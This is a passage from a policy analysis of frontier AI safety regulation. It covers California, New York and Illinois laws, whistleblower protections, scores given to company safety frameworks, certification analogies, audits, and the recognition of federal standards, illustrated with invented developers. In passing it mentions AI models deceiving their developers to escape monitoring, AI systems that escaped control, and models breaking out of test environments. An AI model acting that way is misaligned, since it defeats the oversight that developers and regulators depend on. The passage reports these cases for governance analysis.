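Employees are the most promising of these. California's SB 53 gives the risk staff it protects a strong position in court. If one of them sues for retaliation and shows that reporting a violation contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share its reports with officers and directors every quarter.

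Other employees have some protection too. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblowing law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a violation of law, not a danger that breaks no law. That limit matters less here because a developer that breaches its own framework violates the law. An accountant at Cedar, the invented developer that makes firm promises, should therefore be protected for reporting that Cedar never paid for an audit it claimed to have had.

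Neither law protects contractors, although frontier developers often use them for work such as red-teaming. According to San Francisco Public Press, contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, are more hopeful. They cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously, and note that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert. If they are right, the law could improve conduct even without prosecutions. But employees still need a violation to report, and they can't report a company for failing to be "informed by" a standard when the law doesn't specify what that requires.

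Outsiders can also compare companies in public. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices, and judged those practices to be below the level of the EU Code of Practice. By the institute's next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute still thought these had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-makers. It also linked the updates to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, so its earlier criticism may have had little influence on them.

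None of the nine companies in the summer index earned more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, whose framework names NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, received an F. Google DeepMind, whose framework names no national or international standard, came third. These results suggest that a company gains little in this sort of comparison by naming a standard. They don't show that citing standards is useless, because the grades cover much more than frameworks, including documented harms.

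### Abandoning a commitment

Americans for Responsible Innovation says a company can discard a promise "simply by publishing an updated policy", but the company must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The value of requiring companies to explain changes to their frameworks depends on what they did without that requirement. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers certain documents. Neither company gave a clear reason. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation in February 2026 when it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally.

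A duty to explain would have made the first two changes easier to notice and harder to present as editing. It would not have prevented them, and Anthropic's explanation did not restore its promise.

### Twelve frameworks scored

California's duty is eleven months old, so there is little direct evidence of its effect on conduct. The best starting point is a study of what companies' frameworks committed them to before the duty began. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

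They used 65 weighted criteria from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and others, which adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for a practice described to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

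| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Overall scores ran from 8 per cent, for Cohere, to 34 per cent. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. That score is three times the median, which suggests that many of the gaps are choices. The gap is widest on governance. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but most AI developers don't mention them.

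On some criteria there was almost nothing to copy. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already identified, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

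Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on several criteria that overlap with the requirements of risk-management standards, so their results are relevant to companies that claim to draw on those standards. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for criteria on acceptable risk and for internal audits. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, and seven scored zero on internal audit. However, Stelling and colleagues did not group the frameworks by the standards they cite, and they finished scoring before most of the frameworks' current passages on standards appeared.

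Amazon was one of the seven, although its cloud business holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and so must internally audit the services the certificate covers. Anthropic, which is also certified, scored 25 per cent. A company can evidently run a certified management system for its commercial products and include very little of it in its document on catastrophic risk. Three or four companies are too few to show how common this is, and a company may audit its frontier work without saying so.

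The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little scores lower than a careless one with good writers. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Companies also earned credit for having a threshold even if it was far too high to be useful.

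The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and three of the six authors helped write the paper it comes from. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Other raters reach different results. Meta scores one point above Google DeepMind on this benchmark, while the website AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind 15 points ahead because it also assesses things other than the framework.

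### Factories with certificates

The older standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO 14001, for environmental management, which has a longer record. It also sets out a process, and it does not limit how much a factory may pollute. More than 300,000 organisations held ISO 14001 certificates by 2014.

Many firms certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, seem to have changed little. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek companies during the country's economic crisis, reviews research in which certified firms did not always improve their environmental performance. It reports that this is because firms often adopt the standard symbolically and keep it separate from their daily business. One comparison of certified and uncertified facilities found no significant difference in environmental performance overall. Only the certified facilities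 that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, and a customer could not identify them from the certificate alone.

Certified firms also vary in how thoroughly they follow ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards that includes ISO 9001. In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed certified firms in China and found that they chose to follow the standard more closely when customers monitored them and were likely to punish lapses.

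Other studies have found benefits from certification. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulation. They tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to join. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 matched Californian companies with and without ISO 9001. The certified companies survived longer and grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can't rule out that better managers were more likely to seek certification, so some of the benefit may have come from better management.

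These studies show that adopting a management standard can improve a company, but whether it does depends heavily on who monitors the company. That is not very encouraging for frontier AI, because every company in these studies had at least faced an auditor, whereas a developer can cite ISO/IEC 42001 without being audited. Symbolic adoption would also be much harder to detect, since researchers could count a factory's emissions or regulatory violations, but nobody has an annual figure for how much catastrophic risk a developer creates.

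### Complying or explaining

British listed companies have been subject to a rule closer to the standards clause since the 1990s. Under "comply or explain", a company must either follow each provision of the national corporate governance code or publish its reason for departing from it.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the corporate governance code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it frequently gave standard explanations, from which shareholders could learn little about why the provision did not suit that firm.

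In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed all the others, including those that complied in full. This partly supports Alder. A developer that has thought hard about a standard and rejected it for a good reason may be better run than one that accepts every standard.

The British rule has two advantages over the clause. A company must address each provision of the code, so it can't satisfy the rule just by naming the code. Shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can also vote against its directors, whereas the public can only complain about Alder's.

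### When symbols start to count as compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying a more worrying possibility, that the authorities will come to accept symbols of compliance as actual compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what an employer had to do to comply. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to show how employers filled the gap with visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules.

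*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and four co-authors, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that, over time, judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated.

The meaning of the standards clause could drift in the same way, because the clause doesn't define incorporation and developers are deciding what a passage on standards looks like. If most of them settle on a sentence like OpenAI's "informed by" one, a judge in 2030 could reasonably take that as the normal way to comply. Developers would then be defining what the law requires of them, just as they define their own best practices. This is less likely in New York, which requires more detail, provided the state's new office insists on that detail early.

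But symbolic structures can have real effects, as Edelman recognised. Someone hired for show to run an equal-opportunity office may take the job seriously. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity saw the broadest gains for women and black Americans in management, while diversity training was among the least effective measures. The comparison with AI is loose, but it suggests checking whether citing a standard led a developer to make particular people responsible for applying it.

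### A four-step test

A reader can test whether a developer has really incorporated a standard by looking for the exact provision it cites, the practice that provision led to, evidence that the practice takes place, and an explanation of any departures.

Suppose Birch, the invented developer that once listed ten titles without comment, replaces its list with this:

> Our approach to catastrophic risk draws on the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and industry best practices. We review these regularly and use them throughout our governance processes.

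Cedar writes this instead at the end of 2026:

> Manage 2.4 of the NIST AI RMF 1.0 calls for working mechanisms to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, so since January two engineers on every shift have had authority to shut down any of our models. They rehearse each quarter. If a shutdown takes more than 15 minutes, we fix the cause and repeat the rehearsal within 30 days. This year's four rehearsals took 9, 11, 22 and 12 minutes. We repeated the third after replacing a faulty alarm. The procedure does not cover copies that government customers run on their own servers, which we cannot reach. Those customers have agreed to name their own shutdown staff.

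| Step | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Two whole documents, neither with an edition | Manage 2.4, version 1.0 |
| Practice | "Governance processes" | Two engineers with authority to shut down any model |
| Evidence | None | Four rehearsal times and one repeat |
| Departures | None mentioned | Copies on customers' servers, with a reason and a substitute |

Birch's passage reads smoothly and fails every step. Birch could have written it without opening either document.

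Cedar's passage admits a failure, and most lawyers would want to delete that admission. If Cedar had promised that every shutdown would take less than 15 minutes, the 22-minute rehearsal would have breached its framework, and the passage would have admitted the breach publicly. Cedar instead promised to fix the cause of any slow shutdown and try again, which it did. Developers worried about liability can often protect themselves by committing to a response when a practice falls short, without resorting to weaker wording such as "informed by".

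The test can't show that the rehearsals happened, but it leaves a claim that someone could disprove. An engineer who knew that Cedar had made up the times could report a false statement to the attorney general, while Birch's engineers would have nothing definite to report.

It also cannot prove that the standard caused the practice, since Cedar may have found Manage 2.4 after adopting the practice. Earlier versions of the framework would help show which came first, as would asking when the practice began.

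A developer could also game the test by citing an easy provision, such as one calling for an off switch it would want anyway. Readers should therefore apply the test to the subjects where the scoring study found companies weakest, starting with how much risk the developer will accept and who audits its decisions. Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels does well on every step except evidence, because the company's framework does not show that any model's weights are protected at the recommended level.

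## From citing standards to recognising or setting them

Under the standards clause, a developer picks its own standards and describes how it uses them. Lawmakers and companies have proposed three stronger roles for standards. In deemed compliance, a state treats a company that meets an outside standard as having met the state's own requirements. In outside verification, an independent assessor checks the company against a standard. In the third, a state writes a baseline that every developer must meet.

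Suppose Standard X sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, while state law allows three days. With deemed compliance, Cedar, the invented developer that makes firm promises, could follow Standard X instead of state law. With outside verification, an assessor would check whether Cedar's reports went out within two days. If the state adopted Standard X as its baseline, Cedar would have to report within two days whether or not it wanted to follow the standard.

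### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI asked Governor Newsom for deemed compliance seven weeks before he signed SB 53. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to him from the company's chief global affairs officer, urged the state to consider developers compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice, or when they enter into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and had committed to federal testing of its models, so it expected to qualify on both grounds.

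Lehane argued that duplicate rules would slow American companies competing with Chinese ones, and that federal bodies can run tests that states cannot because they require sensitive information and national security expertise. The need for expertise is a good reason for California to rely on federal test results, but a much weaker reason to excuse a tested company from publishing a framework or reporting incidents, since testing a model doesn't accomplish either. Signatories of the Code publish at most a summary of their frameworks, so Californians could have lost access to the full document.

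The proposal also based compliance on signing the Code so, read literally, it would have treated Cedar as compliant in California even if Cedar had signed the Code and then ignored it. OpenAI was writing a policy letter and presumably assumed that signatories would keep their word, but a legislature would have had to require them to follow the Code.

California did not adopt the idea. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, contains a more careful version. A developer that already has a suitable safety protocol would count as complying with one of the bill's duties if it "agrees to be bound by" the European requirements or makes a specified kind of federal agreement. The law Illinois enacted, SB 315, recognises only federal documents.

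### How the three states recognise federal rules

California and New York accept a federal substitute only for reports of critical safety incidents, while Illinois also accepts one for frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The procedure is much the same in all three states. A state agency designates a federal document, a developer chooses to use it, and the developer then answers to the state for any failure to follow it.

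Suppose Congress requires AI companies to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state's new office may designate the federal law if its reporting rules are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and if the law is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The 48-hour deadline would be strict enough, because New York normally allows 72 hours. The office would still have to compare the incidents that each law covers. New York's law covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so a federal law that covered only injuries and property damage might not be equivalent.

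Cedar could then declare that it will use the federal rule, though nobody can make it do so. The federal rule need not provide for reports to New York, but the summary site PolicyRisk notes that the developer must send the office the same reports at the same time.

From then on, New York law requires Cedar to follow the federal rule. If Cedar reported an incident after 60 hours, it would break state law, even though a competitor still following the state's own rule would have 72 hours. Cedar needs only one reporting procedure but has one day less to report.

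Illinois's engrossed bill would require the state's emergency management agency to designate federal documents that meet all its conditions. A federal document must match the state's rules on incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least about as strict as the state's own. The 48-hour law would not qualify in Illinois because it does not require audits.

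In Illinois, a developer that elected to follow a qualifying federal law would count as complying with all of "this Act", not just the part on incidents, so the election could release it from the standards clause. It would count as compliant only "to the extent that" it follows the federal law, but that wording does not require the federal law to cover everything in the state's. Read literally, the Act could therefore let a federal law that never mentions outside standards displace the clause. The agency can prevent this by refusing to call such a law substantially equivalent. Either way, Cedar would still have to write the passage for California and New York.

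These provisions mostly depend on federal rules that do not exist yet, since Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but they may still be useful to the states. Federal law can override a state law even without an express provision, if the two conflict or Congress meant to regulate the whole field. Morrison Foerster suggests that a court has less reason to find a conflict if the state law already accommodates federal rules.

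### What an auditor in Illinois would judge

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

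The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which cover how an auditor gathers evidence and stays independent but do not describe a safe model. The auditor judges whether the developer complies with the section on frameworks, which requires the developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so the audit largely checks the developer against a document it wrote itself.

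The audit makes specific promises much more credible, but it also gives companies another reason to avoid making them. Cedar promises that two engineers on every shift can shut down any model and will rehearse doing so each quarter. An auditor could check the rosters and rehearsal logs, and report a missed rehearsal as a deviation. The Act would give the auditor little basis for objecting that Cedar's 15-minute target is too slow. Birch, the invented developer whose framework "draws on" NIST and ISO documents, has made no promise that an auditor could find it had broken. The auditor could still conclude that Birch has not described how it incorporates standards, but otherwise its vaguer framework makes the audit easier to pass.

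Accountants developed their auditing standards over decades, and AI auditing has nothing comparable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a July analysis of a California bill, quotes business groups that called the field "virtually non-existent". The groups had a reason to stress this because they were opposing a bill to regulate AI auditors, but the committee's staff largely agreed. The staff thought the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who may audit and what standards they must apply.

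### California's two laws on auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 to supply some of those rules. One of them, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules, but these rules do not settle what auditors should measure.

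SB 813 comes closer to that question. It lets auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks gain the status of independent verification organisation, and gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for granting it. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency has to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria and align with them where practicable. But two approved organisations could still judge the same model differently. One might test whether novices can write a plan for a biological weapon with the model's help, while the other might watch them attempt harmless laboratory work.

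The bill was originally much stronger. In July, it would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards for AI systems, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", which auditors with the special status would apply. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) records that the legislature removed both the commission and the state-written standards on 24 August. The alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the cuts but still opposed the bill.

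The alliance's best objection to SB 813 concerns lawsuits. The bill does not require audits, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the bill is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The alliance complained that the bill does not explain who identifies a standard or how. Suppose a hospital sues Cedar after criminals use its model in an attack. Cedar can point to its audit, while an unaudited competitor facing the same lawsuit would have to explain why it never had one. The bill rules out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, but a court could still treat the failure as one factor among several. Companies may well decide that they need an audit even though it is voluntary.

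Illinois audits begin on California's deadline for finishing its criteria, a year before the registry has to be open, so the first Illinois auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves. More states may follow, since Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

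### A minimum set by the state

Less than three months after California dropped state-written standards from SB 813, its governor's office proposed bringing them back. Governor Newsom had ordered new safety plans in September, in response to alarm over AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. The Government Operations Agency delivered its recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services.

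The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the central recommendation that the state write minimum standards for every AI company instead of leaving companies to choose their own. This would reverse the standards clause, under which Alder, the invented developer that reads the published standards and follows none of them, complies with California's law today. If the state set minimum standards, Alder would have to follow them to comply. The agency also recommended independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

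Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The legislature will have to decide whom the baseline covers, because the proposal's "all AI companies" is far broader than the handful of large developers under SB 53. It will also have to choose between a rule it could write now, requiring every developer to be able to shut down its models and to rehearse doing so, and a limit on how much a model may help a novice build a weapon, which would need measurements that NIST has only begun to standardise.

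New York's Act already gives its office some power to make rules. The office could probably use it to define what it means to describe the use of standards "in detail", for example by requiring developers to name the provision they rely on and the practice that follows from it. It is more doubtful whether the office could demand particular safeguards, because the Act requires developers to describe how they handle the ten items, and an agency's rules normally have to stay within its statute. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the rewritten Act, has a separate bill that, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". He may think the office lacks this power, or he may want to oblige the office to use it. The bill has been in committee since May.

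In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's analysis, a federal center would write voluntary standards and license independent verification organisations. Each large developer would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year to check whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its framework is adequate. Illinois does not ask its auditors to judge adequacy. Trahan's later Frontier Act would go further and require frameworks to meet minimum requirements. Neither proposal is law. Part of the industry also wants Congress to act. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

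| Measure | Role for standards | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York recognition rules | Deemed compliance, incident reports only | Developers that elect to use a federal rule | Enacted |
| Illinois recognition rule | Deemed compliance, including frameworks and audits | Developers that elect to use a federal rule | Enacted |
| Illinois audit | Verification, mostly against the developer's own framework | Large frontier developers | Begins in 2028 |
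| SB 813 | Verification by approved organisations | Nobody has to use one | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | Verification | Auditors | Registry due by January 2029 |
| California recommendations | State baseline | "All AI companies" | Not yet law |
| New York S 10456 | State baseline | Large frontier developers | In committee |
| Great American AI Act | Voluntary federal standards, mandatory verification | Large frontier developers | Discussion draft |

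### Uniformity and expertise

The case for uniform rules is strongest for deemed compliance, which saves a company from doing the same work twice and does the public no harm if the two rules are equivalent. The case is weaker against state baselines. If New York required shutdown within 10 minutes and California within 15, a developer could satisfy both by aiming for 10. The serious difficulty would arise if rules conflicted, for example if one state ordered developers to publish test details that another ordered them to keep secret. So far the states have mostly copied one another. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's approach, or at least to treat it as a floor.

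The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, whereas standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. This was a fair criticism of the original SB 813, which covered AI of every kind, but it is weaker against a baseline for catastrophic risk from a few very large models. The established standards bodies have no special advantage on catastrophic risk, since ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls addressing weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The people who know most about frontier models work for the developers and a few government testing institutes.

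A regulator that needs developers' knowledge risks adopting their preferences as well. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors can expose each other's excuses, but they may all prefer undemanding standards.

Verification has a similar problem. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for third-party audits, compares AI auditors to accounting firms that stake their reputations on each company they approve, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the example also weakens the case for relying on reputation, because Andersen's fear for its own did not stop it from approving those accounts.

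### Speed of revision and immature methods

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up. The Business Software Alliance made a related argument against SB 813, warning that the state might favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field has matured.

A fixed test can become a poor guide while the law still requires it. Suppose that in 2024 a state had required every model to refuse 95 per cent of a fixed list of dangerous questions. Developers could have trained their models on the list. A good score also would not have shown whether a model could break out of its test environment, the possibility that alarmed California two years later.

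But the objection does not apply to every possible requirement. Naming the people who can shut down a model, recording who copies its weights and reporting incidents promptly are mature practices in other industries, and a better benchmark will not make them obsolete. A baseline should begin with such practices and leave thresholds and test methods to published explanations and outside review until the science improves. A legislature could put the lasting duty in the statute and let an agency revise the technical detail. The July version of SB 813 would have done roughly this, with a review of every standard at least once a year, whereas ISO's default schedule allows three years just to write a standard.

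The alliance would prefer companies to run risk management programmes instead, perhaps based on the NIST AI RMF, and to assess the impact of high-risk systems themselves. That would suit a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. It would add little for frontier developers, because they already have to describe how they manage risk and nobody in California checks those descriptions.

Some developers have also stopped arguing that binding rules are premature. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the right testing standards were not yet obvious and that the industry should learn by experimenting. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules modelled on aviation safety, with mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and a power to block their release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois audit. Their support makes it harder for the industry to claim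 that outside checking is unworkable, but it does not show that the methods are ready, because large companies can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals.

### If a recognised federal standard is weakened

Suppose Congress passes the 48-hour reporting law, New York designates it and Cedar chooses to use it. Three years later, Congress extends the deadline to 30 days. Thieves steal the weights of one of Cedar's models and use the model in an attack that injures several people. Cedar reports the theft to the federal agency and to New York on day 20, which is on time under the amended federal law but 17 days late under New York's rule.

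Whether Cedar has broken New York law depends on which version of the federal law the state designated. If the state designated the original text, Cedar has failed to comply with it. If the state designated the law without giving a date, Cedar has a strong defence, because it followed the law that the state told it to follow. New York could reply that a 30-day rule is not substantially equivalent to a 72-hour one and so no longer qualifies for designation. But the equivalence requirement limits what the office may designate, and a court would probably hesitate to penalise a company for relying on a designation that the office had not withdrawn.

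New York's office can revoke its approval, as PolicyRisk notes, but it designates federal rules by regulation, which can take months to change. In Illinois, the agency must issue updated guidance when a federal document stops meeting the conditions, but the engrossed text sets no deadline and does not settle whether a developer's protection ends automatically. A delay matters more in Illinois because recognition there can also replace the state's audit. If Congress abolished federal audits and the agency took most of a year to respond, Cedar could miss an entire annual audit without breaking the law.

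The states could avoid most of this by designating a dated version and providing that recognition ends, say, 60 days after any material amendment unless the agency renews it. Developers would have time to return to the state's rule, and Congress could not loosen New York's requirements by loosening its own.

A federal standard can also weaken while its text stays the same. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the federal center that tests AI models, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. If a federal agency stopped pursuing late reports, the state laws would remain fairly effective, because breaching the designated federal rule also breaches state law. A state could still penalise Cedar for missing a clear 48-hour deadline.

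That protection disappears when the standard depends on a federal official's judgement. A state cannot easily enforce a duty to test a model "to the center's satisfaction" if the center has become lenient. Secrecy would make this worse, because a state can hardly judge whether a federal rule is equivalent to its own without reading it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the new federal process for advanced models were still confidential in August.

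OpenAI's original proposal would have offered the least protection against a weakened standard. By signing a federal testing agreement, Cedar would have stayed compliant in California even if the center had cut its testing from three weeks to an afternoon. OpenAI's letter included no test of equivalence that California could have used to withdraw recognition.
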